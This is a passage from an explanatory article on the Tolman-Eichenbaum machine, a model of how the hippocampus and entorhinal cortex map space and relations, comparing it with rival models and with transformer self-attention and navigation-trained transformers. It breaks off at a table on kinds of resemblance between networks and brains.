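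TEM has two main parts. One, named after Tolman, tracks location within a general structure. The other, named after the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, stores which object is at which location in the current environment. Eichenbaum thought the hippocampus contributes to navigation mainly by remembering relations. Whittington and colleagues match the location code to the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells, and the object code to the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex. In their account, the hippocampus corresponds to the units that combine the two codes.

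### The loop, step by step

A toy version of TEM can solve the loop with four location units, named west, east, south and north. The cat is in the south-west corner, so the location code g there is (1, 0, 1, 0).

The first operation updates the location:

g(t+1) = σ(g(t) Wₐ).

Here Wₐ is a table of weights for the move a, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. In this example, σ leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, the weights for north and south swap the last two numbers of the code, and the weights for east and west swap the first two.

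| Move | Location code g | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Cat |
| North | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Dog |
| East | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Frog |
| South | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Pig |
| West | (1, 0, 1, 0) | ? |

The last move brings back the code from the start.

The second operation binds each object to its location. The object code x has one number for each animal, so the dog is (0, 1, 0, 0). The model multiplies every number in x by every number in g, which is called taking their outer product, and lists the results as a single vector:

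p = flatten(xᵀg).

This gives 16 numbers, one for each pairing of an animal with a location unit. At the dog, only two of these conjunctive units are active, dog–west and dog–north.

The third operation stores the result in a table of connections between the conjunctive units:

M = Σ pᵀp,

where the sum runs over the nodes visited so far. Each visit strengthens the connections between units that are active together. This is called Hebbian learning, and it can store a memory after a single visit.

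The fourth operation retrieves a memory. After the move west, the model has a location code but no object. It forms a query q by giving each conjunctive unit the value of its location unit, whatever its animal. It then passes the query through the stored connections:

qM = Σ (q·p) p.

This brings back every stored pattern p in proportion to its match with the query. The match here is just the number of active location units that the two places share, which is 2 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 0 for the frog and 1 for the pig. Each stored pattern has two active units, so adding up the retrieved activity for each animal gives

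cat 4, dog 2, frog 0, pig 2.

The model predicts the cat.

The full model is larger, with 120 location units and 400 conjunctive units. It repeats the retrieval step up to five times and applies a non-linear function each time. This makes the memory an *attractor network*, whose activity tends to settle into one of its stored patterns. Further layers turn the result into a prediction.

Nothing in the memory links the pig to the cat. The model predicts correctly because the weights for west undo the effect of those for east, and the weights for south undo the effect of those for north. As in the one-dimensional grid code from the second section, relations among the codes match steps between places, but here the model gets from one code to the next with a table of weights rather than by addition. If the weights for west left the code unchanged, the model would wrongly predict the pig. Experimenters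 have not yet produced such a specific error in rats.

The four-unit code repeats every two steps, so places two steps apart get the same code. Adding units with other periods would distinguish them, as the extra modules do in the one-dimensional grid code.

In a new environment, the model keeps the weights for the moves and starts with an empty memory. If the four animals were in different corners, or the corners held four new animals, it would still need to visit each corner only once.

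TEM can also use its memory in reverse to correct errors in path integration. It forms a query from the current object, retrieves the location codes stored with that object, and adjusts its current location code towards them. The object only partly identifies the location, because Whittington and colleagues placed 45 kinds of object at random over up to 127 nodes, so the same object often appeared in several places.

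### How the model learns the weights

In the toy example, the weights for each move were set by hand. TEM learns them by making predictions in many environments that share a structure but differ in size and in where the objects are. It has two kinds of weights. The memory connections M change at every step, and the experimenters reset them to zero whenever the agent enters a new environment. The network weights, including those for the moves, change through ordinary training, which adjusts them once every 25 steps. Because the memory starts empty each time, only the network weights can carry knowledge from one environment to the next.

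The location code must differ between places so that their memories don't blend. It must also be the same each time the agent returns to a place, whatever route it took, so that the model can retrieve the memory it stored on an earlier visit.

The agent typically took 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each two-dimensional environment before moving to the next. TEM needed about 200 to 300 environments to learn the structure fully. After that, it could predict the object at a node on its second visit, whichever link it arrived by. Its accuracy in a new environment followed the proportion of nodes it had visited, not the proportion of links it had travelled.

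In real surroundings, nearby places often look alike, which would help a model predict what comes next. Whittington and colleagues removed this clue by placing the objects at random, so any spatial pattern in the location code must come from how the moves combine, not from similarities between neighbouring objects.

### Families and rankings

The same design works for some non-spatial relations. Whittington and colleagues trained TEM on family trees of 15 or 31 people, in which the moves were ten relations such as "parent" and "sibling". When the input included that Bob is the brother of Fran's mother, the model could name Fran as Bob's niece even though that link had not been in the input.

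TEM was also trained on rankings of four to six items, where each move was a number of places up or down. If A ranks above B, B above C, C above D and D above E, the item three places above E is B. TEM gave the correct answer for new sets of items. This is a form of transitive inference, working out how two things compare from how each compares with others. Animals seem to need the hippocampus for it.

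The order of moves matters in a family tree, unlike in flat space. North then east leads to the same place as east then north, but a father's brother is an uncle, while a brother's father is usually one's own father. Adding up steps can't capture this, because a sum is the same in any order. TEM can, because each move has its own table of weights, and applying two tables in a different order can give a different result.

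The method works only if a move means the same thing wherever the agent makes it. In their 2022 review, Whittington and colleagues note that many social networks fail this condition. A person can have dozens of friends, so knowing that the agent took a "friend of" step does not determine whom it reached. The experimenters also labeled each relation. TEM had to learn how "parent" and "sibling" combine, but did not have to learn that Bob's link to his mother is the same kind as Emily's link to hers.

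### Grid cells, place cells and others

When the agent wandered around two-dimensional environments, the location units developed repeating patterns of activity. Some fired in lattices like those of grid cells, with several spacings and offsets. Others fired in parallel stripes, like the band cells that experimenters have reported near the entorhinal cortex's grid cells. A lattice unit kept its spacing in a new environment, and units in the same module that fired at neighboring locations in one environment also did so in the others.

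The patterns were always periodic, but the lattices were not always triangular. Some units formed square lattices, even in environments whose nodes were arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Whittington and colleagues conclude that the two demands on the location code are enough to produce grid-like and band-like patterns. They also found more grid-like units relative to band-like ones when training discouraged high activity.

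Other kinds of unit appeared when the agent moved differently. If it spent more time near the edges, some location units fired along them, like the *border cells* of the entorhinal cortex. If it tended to head for certain objects, some units fired at a fixed distance and direction from any of them, like *object-vector cells*. The object-vector units also required changes to the model. The designers added a signal that the agent had reached one of these objects, sent it to only one module, and changed that module's activation function. They also hid the agent's moves from the part of the network that makes predictions, to encourage it to anticipate them.

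The conjunctive units mostly fired in one area, like place cells, and their fields varied in size. These fields moved when the agent entered a new environment. When the special objects were present, some units fired at a fixed distance and direction from one object but not from others, as certain hippocampal neurons do.

TEM also reproduces the responses of some hippocampal cells that encode more than location. In a 2020 experiment by Sun, Tonegawa and others, mice ran laps of a track and got a reward on every fourth lap. Some of their hippocampal cells fired at the same place on every lap, some fired mainly on one of the four laps, and others gradually changed their firing from lap to lap. TEM developed all three kinds of unit when a special object appeared every four laps. On another track, the mice's cells changed where they fired but tended to keep their preferred lap, and TEM's units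 did the same.

In the model, the preferred lap comes from the location units, which represent four laps as one long loop. The model therefore predicts that some entorhinal cells will also distinguish the laps, which Sun and colleagues had not tested because they recorded only in the hippocampus. It makes a stricter prediction for a virtual-reality track with a section that looks different on each lap. Every hippocampal cell that fires in that section should fire there on only one lap, while some entorhinal cells should still fire there on every lap.

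### What remapping should preserve

The way TEM combines objects and locations limits how its place-like units can remap. In the toy example, the cat–south unit fires in the south-west corner. If the cat is in the south-east corner of a second environment, the cat–south unit fires there instead, and the cat–west unit falls silent. If the cat were in one of the northern corners, the cat–south unit would fall silent, because it can fire only where the south unit is also active.

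In a larger environment, each lattice unit is active at many places, so a conjunctive unit's field can move from near one peak to near another. The new field can look random to someone who records only place cells. TEM therefore predicts that if a place cell's field overlaps one of a grid cell's peaks in one environment, it will tend to overlap one of the same grid cell's peaks in the next.

Whittington and colleagues tested this with recordings from two earlier experiments. In the first, seven rats explored two boxes, each one metre square, with different textures, sights and smells. In the second, four mice explored a 60-centimetre square box and a virtual box of the same size. In both experiments, the place cells remapped and the grids shifted between boxes, so the animals had not mistaken one box for the other.

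For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the place cell's peak, the spot where the place cell fired most, in both environments. They then calculated the correlation between the two environments' values across all pairs. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with the place cells' peaks moved to random positions or swapped for those of other cells.

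| Recordings | Pairs of cells | Correlation | Chance of a result this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, strict selection | 115 | 0.32 | Below 1 per cent |
| Rats, looser selection | 255 | 0.63 | Below 5 per cent |
| Mice, strict selection | 64 | 0.27 | Below 5 per cent |
| Mice, looser selection | 148 | 0.54 | Below 5 per cent |

The higher correlations in the looser selections do not mean that the effect is stronger, because those selections kept differences in overall firing rate between grid cells. The strict selection removed these differences by replacing each grid cell's recorded firing with an idealised lattice. When the differences remain, a grid cell that fires strongly everywhere will have high values in both environments, wherever the place cells fire. The comparison with shuffled data accounts for this, so it is a better guide to the effect than the size of the correlation.

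A second measure used the distance from the place cell's peak to the nearest peak of the grid cell. The result was significant for the rats but narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for the mice. The same calculation on TEM's units gave a correlation of 0.31, close to the strict results for the animals. This correlation is well below 1 because TEM's conjunctive units are linked across modules, and the analysis did not sort the pairs by module.

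This is reasonable evidence that remapping is not completely random. But the samples are small, and because each cell could appear in several pairs, the 115 pairs provide less evidence than 115 independent pairs would. The paper's abstract describes the cells as simultaneously recorded, but the analysis required only that the two cells in a pair came from the same animal, sometimes in different sessions. The result also doesn't confirm every part of TEM, because any model with stable connections from grid cells to place cells should make a similar prediction, even if it doesn't learn the structure of space.

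### Three rival models

The successor representation, clone-structured graphs and the grid scaffold also explain some of what place cells do. They differ from TEM in what they store, which affects what they can predict in a new environment.

| Model | What it stores | What it can reuse elsewhere | Could it predict the cat on the first trip west? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | Weights for moves, and memories of objects at locations | The weights for moves | Yes, after training in other environments |
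| Successor representation | How much each place leads to each other place | Nothing, in its basic form | No |
| Clone-structured graph | Links between copies of each observation | The links, if the layout is the same | Only if it has already learned that layout |
| Grid scaffold | Links between grid states and observations | The grid states and the shifts between them | Yes, because its designers supply a grid code |

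The *successor representation* is a table of how often an animal can expect to visit each place in future, given where it is now. Later visits count for less. If T is the table of probabilities of going from each place to each other place in one step, the successor representation is

S = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

The table I counts the current visit, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later visits lose weight.

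Suppose a rat moves at random along the three-place track, always turning back at the ends, and γ is 0.5. From the left end, its expected visits are 1.17 to the left end, 0.67 to the middle and 0.17 to the right end. From the middle, they are 0.33, 1.33 and 0.33. If there is one unit of food at the right end, the value of each place is the expected visits to the right end from there: 0.17 for the left end, 0.33 for the middle and 1.17 for the right end. The rat can find the food by always going to the neighbouring place with the highest value, without searching through routes.

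In 2017, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman noticed that the rows of this table resemble the firing of place cells. They also found that its eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table rescales without changing their shape, resemble the firing of grid cells. On this account, a place cell's activity depends on where the animal usually goes as well as where it is. Whittington and colleagues explain in their review that the theory's main weakness is that the table is specific to one way of behaving. If a new barrier appears, or the food moves and the rat should take different routes, it may no longer find the best path by following the values. In its basic form, the successor representation also has to be learned again in each new environment.

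George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, suspect that any method with a table of transitions could produce grid-like eigenvectors, and that these may have no bearing on behaviour. Their model addresses a different problem, that distinct places can look the same. It has several units, called clones, for each observation, and learns which clone tends to follow which after each action. Two identical-looking corners can then have different clones because the places around them differ.

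In one test, a simulated agent wandered for 50,000 steps around a room with 48 locations but only four colours. The model recovered the layout perfectly. In another test, the model learned from separate walks in two rooms that shared a corner. It joined the rooms at that corner, so it could plan routes between them. It did not confuse the shared corner with an identical patch elsewhere in the first room.

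George and colleagues also kept a learned graph and let the agent walk around the edge of a new room with the same layout but different observations. After only 20 steps, the model could plan shortcuts through places the agent had not visited in that room. But Whittington and colleagues say in their review that the model has to learn each map afresh. Both claims can be true if the model can reuse a graph only when the new environment closely matches an old one. A stored graph has a boundary, and a larger room would extend beyond it. TEM trained in environments of several sizes, and its periodic code can continue past any boundary.

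Clone-structured graphs have advantages too. They can plan a route to any chosen goal and handle uncertain observations, whereas the published version of TEM predicts what the agent will find but does not choose where it goes. They also reproduce the cells that distinguish laps, so those cells are not evidence for TEM over clone-structured graphs. Remapping occurs in the model because different rooms use different clones, and it is partial if training stops early. George and colleagues treat grid-cell output as just another kind of observation, so the model as described gives no clear reason to expect the link between place and grid cells that Whittington and colleagues found.

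The third rival model starts with a grid code instead of learning one. In *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) connect several modules of grid cells to hippocampal cells with fixed random weights. The model learns the return connections once and then keeps them fixed. Together these cells produce a *scaffold*, a large set of stable patterns that exist before the model has any memories. The model then learns by attaching observations to these patterns.

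Ten modules of 100 states each give 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, patterns from around a thousand grid and hippocampal cells. The scaffold's memories gradually lose detail as more are stored, whereas many standard memory networks fail suddenly when overloaded and lose even old memories. After learning 11 rooms in turn, the model could still use a landmark to locate itself in any of them.

Like TEM, the scaffold can predict landmarks along a new route, because movement signals shift the grid code in the same way whichever path the agent takes. Its place-like cells also remap, because it starts each room at a random point in the grid code. Since its connections from grid cells to hippocampal cells are fixed, it should also preserve some of the relation between the two cell types. So we can't tell from the remapping data whether the brain learns the structure of space from experience, as TEM does, or starts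 with much of it in place.

The models differ more clearly on non-spatial tasks. Chandra and colleagues store a series of events by attaching each one to the next step of a path through the grid states, and the path can be arbitrary. This let their network recall a sequence of 14,000 scaffold states, whereas a standard memory network failed within about 50 steps. But remembering a sequence is different from learning a rule, such as that a father's brother is an uncle. TEM learns such rules by changing its location code to suit the task, so it predicts that relations among entorhinal cells will change when a task's structure changes, whereas the scaffold's grid states stay the same for every task. A recording could in principle decide between the two models, but Whittington and colleagues allow that grid cells might stay fixed while other entorhinal cells change, which would make the result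 harder to interpret.

Modellers are also relaxing some of the scaffold's fixed assumptions. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* (2025) describes a version that uses a different rule to learn the connections from hippocampal cells to grid cells and has a second learning speed.

### What is learned and what is built in

Whittington and colleagues stress that TEM learns all its representations. This is true of its units' firing patterns, but the designers made many choices that shaped them.

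| Part of TEM | What the designers supplied | What training determined |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A distinct label for each object and each kind of move | How the moves combine |
| Location units | Their separation from object units, and five modules | Where each unit fires, and at what spacing |
| Conjunctive units | Fixed wiring that multiplies object and location signals | Where each unit fires, through the location code |
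| Memory | The Hebbian rule, the retrieval process and a fresh start in each environment | Location codes that make the memory useful |

Place-like fields and remapping follow largely from these choices. A conjunctive unit is active only when a certain object signal and a certain location signal arrive together, so it usually fires in just a few places. When the objects move, it has to fire somewhere else or stop firing. The periodic location codes are more informative because they emerged as training reduced prediction errors, without anyone specifying a lattice.

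Even so, the environments were themselves regular lattices, in which each move had the same effect almost everywhere. The designers also encouraged the modules to develop different spacings. They let memories in the modules intended for large scales influence memories in the modules intended for small scales, but not the reverse, and they required the smallest-scale module to predict each observation directly. They report that this made learning faster without changing accuracy.

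The periodic code is the best candidate for a solution that TEM and the brain may have reached independently. The designers took the division of labour between location, object and conjunctive units from a theory of how the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus work together, so it is not an independent discovery. The training procedure is not a realistic account of how a brain learns, and Whittington and colleagues present TEM as a model of what these regions compute rather than of their biological details.

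Some of the help with inputs is unnecessary. The spatial memory pipeline, a similar model that Benigno Uria and colleagues described in 2020, starts from the pixels of a simulated animal's view and from movements relative to its own body. It has to learn directions and objects from these inputs, and it also develops many of the cell types found in the hippocampal region. But its designers, like those of the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, built in separate modules for path integration and memory.

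## In what sense is a transformer like the hippocampus?

The clearest similarity is mathematical. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM), a model of the hippocampal region, retrieves a memory by adding up its past experiences, each weighted by how well its location matches the current one. A transformer's self-attention does almost the same thing, and TEM's location code corresponds to a position encoding. How relevant this similarity is to the brain depends on how good a model TEM is. Transformers can also learn map-like codes. In the best-known case, grid-like patterns appeared in a part that researchers had redesigned to work like TEM. Unmodified transformers trained on navigation can form maps too, but whether they do depends on the task.

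### How self-attention works

In self-attention, a transformer multiplies the activation vector at each position in a sequence by three tables of learned weights, which gives a *query* q, a *key* k and a *value* v. To update position t, it compares the query there with the key at each position s by taking their dot product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

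yₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ vₛ, where wₜₛ = exp(β qₜ·kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β qₜ·kᵣ).

The formula for the weights, called the *softmax*, makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Standard transformers set it to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose there are two stored memories with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (1, 0).

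| How the weights are calculated | First memory | Second memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products alone | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax with β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Softmax with β = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Dot products alone work well here because the keys are orthogonal. If the second key were (0.8, 0.6), the dot products would be 1 and 0.8, and the wrong memory would get 44 per cent of the total weight. A softmax with β = 20 would cut its share to 2 per cent. This sharpening helps a network distinguish many similar memories.

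### From TEM's memory to self-attention

TEM stores each experience s as a pattern pₛ, which has one entry for every pairing of an object unit with a location unit (see the previous section). To predict the object at its current location, it forms a query q that contains the location but no object, and retrieves Σₛ (q·pₛ) pₛ, a sum over past experiences.

Whittington and colleagues show that this expression can be simplified. Let |x| be the sum of the entries of an object code x, and |g| the sum of the entries of a location code g. The query treats all objects alike, so its match with a stored pattern splits into two factors:

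q·pₛ = |xₛ| (gₜ·gₛ).

To read off the object, TEM adds up the retrieved pattern over the location units, which turns each pₛ into |gₛ| xₛ. The retrieved object is therefore

Σₛ |xₛ| |gₛ| (gₜ·gₛ) xₛ.

If |xₛ| and |gₛ| are the same for every memory, their product is a constant α, and the result is

α Σₛ (gₜ·gₛ) xₛ.

This is self-attention without the softmax. The query is the current location code, the keys are the past location codes, and the values are the objects found there.

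In the loop of four animals from the previous section, the matches gₜ·gₛ are 2, 1, 0 and 1, and α is 2, so this formula gives the same scores as before. A softmax of the matches with β = 5 would instead give the cat 98.7 per cent of the weight.

The derivation simplifies the full TEM, covering only one retrieval step and omitting the non-linear function. It also assumes that |xₛ| and |gₛ| don't vary between memories. Whittington and colleagues think training would probably keep them constant, since otherwise some memories would be easier to retrieve regardless of relevance. They build on a 2020 result by Hubert Ramsauer and others, who showed that self-attention is closely related to Hopfield networks, a classic type of attractor memory.

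The same algebra works in reverse. If the query contains an object but no location, the memory returns the places where the model has encountered similar objects. If the query contains both, the object and location similarities multiply.

TEM's location code also serves as a position encoding, but it encodes location in the environment, whereas a standard encoding marks an item's place in the sequence. After one step each north, east, south and west, the standard encoding has advanced four positions, while TEM's location code has returned to its starting value.

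### Three changes to the transformer

Whittington and colleagues used this result to build TEM-t, a transformer version of TEM. They made three changes to the standard design.

| Part | Standard transformer | TEM-t |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | All depend on both content and position | Queries and keys depend only on position, and values only on the stimulus |
| What each step can attend to | The whole sequence, in the original design | Only earlier steps (causal masking) |
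| Position encoding | Fixed waves that mark the step number | A code updated by each move, with learned weights |

Causal masking is normal in language models, which have to predict text without seeing what comes next. The change to the position encoding is much more unusual, because TEM-t updates the encoding after each move by the same rule that TEM uses for its location code.

Whittington and colleagues trained TEM-t to predict objects in many two-dimensional environments. Some units in its position encoding, which had been changed to follow TEM's rule, developed lattices like those of grid cells, and others developed parallel stripes like those of band cells. Whittington and colleagues say this is unsurprising because TEM-t and TEM are so closely related. The result doesn't show that self-attention produces grid-like codes. A standard transformer could not learn them in its position encoding,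 because its designers fix that encoding in advance.

TEM-t learned much faster than TEM. It needed fewer examples to predict objects along links the agent had never taken, and each training update took less time. But Whittington and colleagues say they can't claim the comparison is fair, because they used the original TEM code without optimising its speed. They also stopped training after 20,000 updates, although TEM can need up to 50,000.

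### Memory units that resemble place cells

In 2020, Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield proposed a way for neurons to carry out something like self-attention. *Feature neurons* hold the query and drive *memory neurons*, one for each stored memory. Each memory neuron's activity is the softmax weight of its memory. The memory neurons then drive the output through connections that hold the values.

In the four-animal loop with β = 5, the memory neuron for the cat has an activity of 0.987 in the south-west corner and less than 0.01 in every other corner, so it behaves like a place cell with its field in that corner. Whittington and colleagues found similar place-like units in TEM-t, and the units' fields moved at random from one environment to the next.

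Random remapping does not fit the recordings in the previous section, where place cells tended to keep some of their relation to grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may also contain feature neurons, which get their spatial firing from grid cells and so keep that relation. A mixture of feature neurons and randomly remapping neurons could produce the modest correlation in the recordings. The original TEM could produce it too, so the correlation does not favour either account.

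TEM-t has an advantage over TEM when a memory links more than two brain regions. Adding a region with 100 units would multiply the number of TEM's conjunctive units by 100, whereas TEM-t would need only 100 more feature neurons, because a single memory neuron can point to patterns in any number of regions. This fits the *hippocampal indexing theory*, which says that the hippocampus stores something like an index to patterns of activity elsewhere in the brain. But since each memory needs its own neuron, the number of memories TEM-t can store grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

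### Three claims about transformers and the hippocampus

It is easy to run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a transformer computes nearly the same thing as part of a hippocampal model | The derivation of self-attention from TEM's memory | Whether the hippocampus works as the model does |
| A modified transformer learns codes like those of grid and place cells | The units in TEM-t | Whether a transformer would learn them without the modifications |
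| Ordinary language models learn similar codes | Studies of models trained on ordinary text | Everything, as far as TEM-t is concerned, since it had no such training |

Whittington and colleagues rest their case on the first claim. They call transformers close to the brain because transformers are mathematically related to carefully formulated models of the hippocampal region, and they say explicitly that their reason is not that the two learn the same representations. Work such as *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the third claim, which neither the algebra nor TEM-t's units can establish.

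Even the mathematical result may not be specific to the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, and that activity inside transformers predicts activity in the brain's language areas. They suggest that other parts of the cortex might work similarly, using their own short-term memories. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares the function of a whole transformer with that of the hippocampal region, describing both as systems that bind items into relations and retrieve them from partial cues. It argues that other functions, such as working memory, need separate systems, and that asking whether individual parts of a transformer look like hippocampal neurons misses the point.

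### Position codes that depend on the input

TEM-t is hard to scale. Each position code depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them in order, whereas an ordinary transformer can process a whole training sequence at once. Designers also have to specify which of TEM-t's inputs are moves.

Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, describe transformers that avoid both problems for simple spaces. The model calculates an amount of movement Δ from each item in the sequence, and rotates its position code by the angle ωΔ, where ω is a learned speed. Rotations in the same plane add up, so the angle after t items is

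ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ).

The model can compute these running totals in parallel. For example, if the input is "right, cat, right, dog, left", the movements could be 1, 0, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 1, so the agent is one step to the right of where it started. A MapFormer uses several rotations with different speeds, much as the grid system uses modules with different spacings.

One version keeps position separate from content and multiplies the similarity in position by the similarity in content, as TEM's algebra suggests. Another rotates the queries and keys directly. If every item moved the position code by the same fixed amount, this second version would be identical to RoPE, a position encoding that many language models use.

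Rambaud and colleagues trained single-layer MapFormers to predict objects on a two-dimensional grid, without telling them which inputs were moves. When the agent returned to a place it had visited, the best versions were right at least 99 per cent of the time, even on sequences twice as long and grids twice as wide as those in training. A four-layer transformer with RoPE was right 82 per cent of the time under training conditions and 68 per cent on the longer sequences and wider grids. Inside one of the trained MapFormers, objects barely shifted the position code, and opposite moves shifted it in opposite directions. When Rambaud and colleagues limited movement in the position code to one dimension, this type of MapFormer still solved a one-dimensional track but was right only 66 per cent of the time on the grid.

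The same mechanism works for nested brackets such as "[ ]", where the model must track which brackets are still open. It learned to move one way for an opening bracket and back for the matching closing one. After training on sequences of 32 brackets nested up to four deep, MapFormers could handle sequences four times as long and others nested eight levels deeper, which the transformers used for comparison could not.

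The benefit for ordinary language was small. Rambaud and colleagues trained 12-layer models on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The MapFormer's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, averaged 18.79 over five runs, compared with 19.14 for the model with RoPE. The MapFormer was not clearly better on a test of grammar. Whittington and colleagues had suggested that grammar might be the structure position codes should capture in language, but this experiment gives that idea little support. One possible reason is that word order matters, and adding up movements can't capture order, as with the family trees in the previous section. MapFormers can learn structures in which order matters, but only by computing positions one after another, as TEM-t does.

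Other designers have added parts modelled on the hippocampal region. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hippoformer*, combine a transformer with a more efficient relative of TEM and report better generalisation when predicting two- and three-dimensional environments. *Bio-Inspired Spatial Reasoning Transformer* reports an 8.1 per cent improvement on a test of spatial reasoning in text from a model with ready-made grid-cell and place-cell modules. In *Transformer as a hippocampal memory consolidation model based on NMDAR-inspired nonlinearity*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) gave transformers an activation function that imitates the NMDA receptor, a molecule important for hippocampal learning, and found that it shifted information from short-term to long-term memory. These studies show that ideas from the hippocampus can be useful in engineering, but not that transformers arrive at the same solutions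 on their own.

### When close matches are a problem

Self-attention gives some weight to memories that only partly match the query. He and Wu (2026) argue in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* that this is one reason transformers often fail on sequences longer than those in training. A partial match shows how far apart two positions are, and longer sequences contain distances that never came up in training. The training examples therefore don't determine how the network should handle those distances. By contrast, whether two positions are the same has only two possible answers, however long the sequence is.

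A memory built by He and Wu uses only exact matches. Its position codes, which they call clocks, are made of cycles with periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Like the grid code in the second section, each clock has as many states as the product of its periods, which is 2,310. A small neural network moves the clocks. It receives the current symbol and whatever the memory recorded the last time a clock showed a matching reading, but never the readings themselves. To reverse a string, the network can move a clock one step forward for each symbol it receives and one step back for each symbol it produces.

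Thirty runs of this machine learned their task on strings of up to 40 symbols, and 27 of them also worked on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. None of the 19 transformer runs that learned their training lengths worked on the longer strings. Some of the machines, trained on at most five symbols, reversed a string of a million symbols without error after He and Wu gave them longer cycles, without retraining.

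He and Wu also retrained the machine with partial matches allowed. It still learned the tasks at the training lengths, but at length 500 its accuracy on tasks that needed memory fell to between 48 and 71 per cent. This is good evidence that exact matching was responsible for much of the success. However, He and Wu built the cycles and the matching rule into the machine, and only the controlling network learned, so the results show what such a memory can do but not whether the hippocampus works this way.

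### Maps in transformers trained to navigate

A transformer can predict an environment well and still be hard to use for planning a route through it. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on random walks through a room with 300 locations but only four colours, so many locations looked the same. It predicted the next colour correctly 99 per cent of the time. To find a route between two locations, they generated 100 random continuations of a walk and looked for one that reached the goal. This gave a shorter route than the one the agent had already walked in only 30 per cent of problems, and those routes were about 17 times as long as the shortest possible route.

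Dedieu and colleagues then changed the transformer so that it compressed its state at each step into one of 1,000 codes and predicted the next three colours from that code and the planned moves. They could draw a map of the room by counting which code followed which after each move. An ordinary route-finding program used the map to find a shortest path in over 99 per cent of problems. When the transformer predicted only one colour ahead, it gave the same code to different places with identical neighbours. The resulting map contained false short cuts, and the success rate fell to 7 per cent.

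The transformer used these codes to make its predictions, but the separate program used the map to plan. Generating random walks is a bad way to plan even with an accurate map, so the unmodified transformer's poor results don't show that it lacked one.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the unmodified design of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training data consisted only of sequences of moves and place names in four-by-four grids, with different names in each grid. One network learned to continue random walks. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear probe could estimate a place's coordinates, accounting for about 93 per cent of their variation.

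Baumgartner and colleagues then set the network's activations for past moves to zero, to test after which layer it could do without them. On loops of four to 12 steps, the network almost always failed if they did this in an early layer, and always succeeded if they did it in the eighth layer or later. By then, it must have transferred the information it needed to other activations. The test does not show that the network relied on the coordinates the probe had found. Changing a place's coordinates and checking whether the network made the corresponding mistake would be stronger evidence.

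Two other networks with the same design learned to produce shortest paths, but neither formed such a clean map. Both depended on the record of moves through all 12 layers. The first was trained on walks that visited every place exactly once. It was always right on new problems of that kind, but on five-by-five grids it found only 3.6 per cent of the paths from one edge to the opposite one. The network trained on random walks predicted valid next steps on grids of that size with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The second shortest-path network was a copy of the first, trained further on random walks. It generalised better but still depended on the moves in every layer. A transformer's design therefore doesn't determine whether it learns a map, even when the task is navigation.

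Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied how a transformer uses a map to choose actions. They gave a three-layer network a record of an agent's exploration, including any rewards, and trained it to predict the best move from a given place. They then tested it in new environments without changing its weights. On five-by-five grids, it performed almost optimally after the agent had found the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a short cut in over 60 per cent of simulations, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

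As the record grew longer, the network's activations came to reflect the layout of the grid. The same location also produced similar activations in different environments, as TEM's location code does. Fang and Rajan could estimate the agent's coordinates and the direction of the goal from the second layer. When they stopped that layer from attending to memories of places near the agent or the goal, the network chose worse moves, but blocking memories of the places in between made little difference.

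The network therefore seems to find shortcuts by comparing two positions, without working through the route between them. The grid code would let an animal do this by subtracting one position from the other. By contrast, the replayed paths that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded in rats ran through the places along the way.

In branching mazes, where the straight-line direction to the goal is little help, a network with the same design learned another method. It marked its memories of the path from the maze's entrance to the reward. If the agent was on that path, the network read the correct turn from the marked memories. Otherwise, it sent the agent back towards the entrance. Its activations reflected the branching layout only roughly, but this was enough because only six of the maze's 127 places required a choice between left and right.

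## Do place-like and grid-like units show that a network works as the brain does?

Place-like and grid-like units do not by themselves show that a network works as the brain does. Some networks trained to keep track of position develop units that fire in lattices, but most networks that learn the task do not, and the lattices depend heavily on what researchers train the network to output. Units that look like place cells occur even in untrained networks designed to recognise objects. We would have better evidence of a shared solution if a network's whole pattern of activity had the same structure as the brain's, if it changed in the same order during learning, or if removing the matching units caused the same failure. Some models meet one of these standards and fail another.

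### Four kinds of resemblance

| What matches | What researchers compare | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | Where one unit and one neuron are active | With many units to choose from, some will look right by chance |
| Population geometry | How similar the patterns across all units are to one another | Different mechanisms can produce the same shape |
| Course of learning | The order in which the patterns change during training | The task itself may favour a certain order |
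| Causal role | What goes wrong when researchers remove or alter the units | The damage may have side effects |

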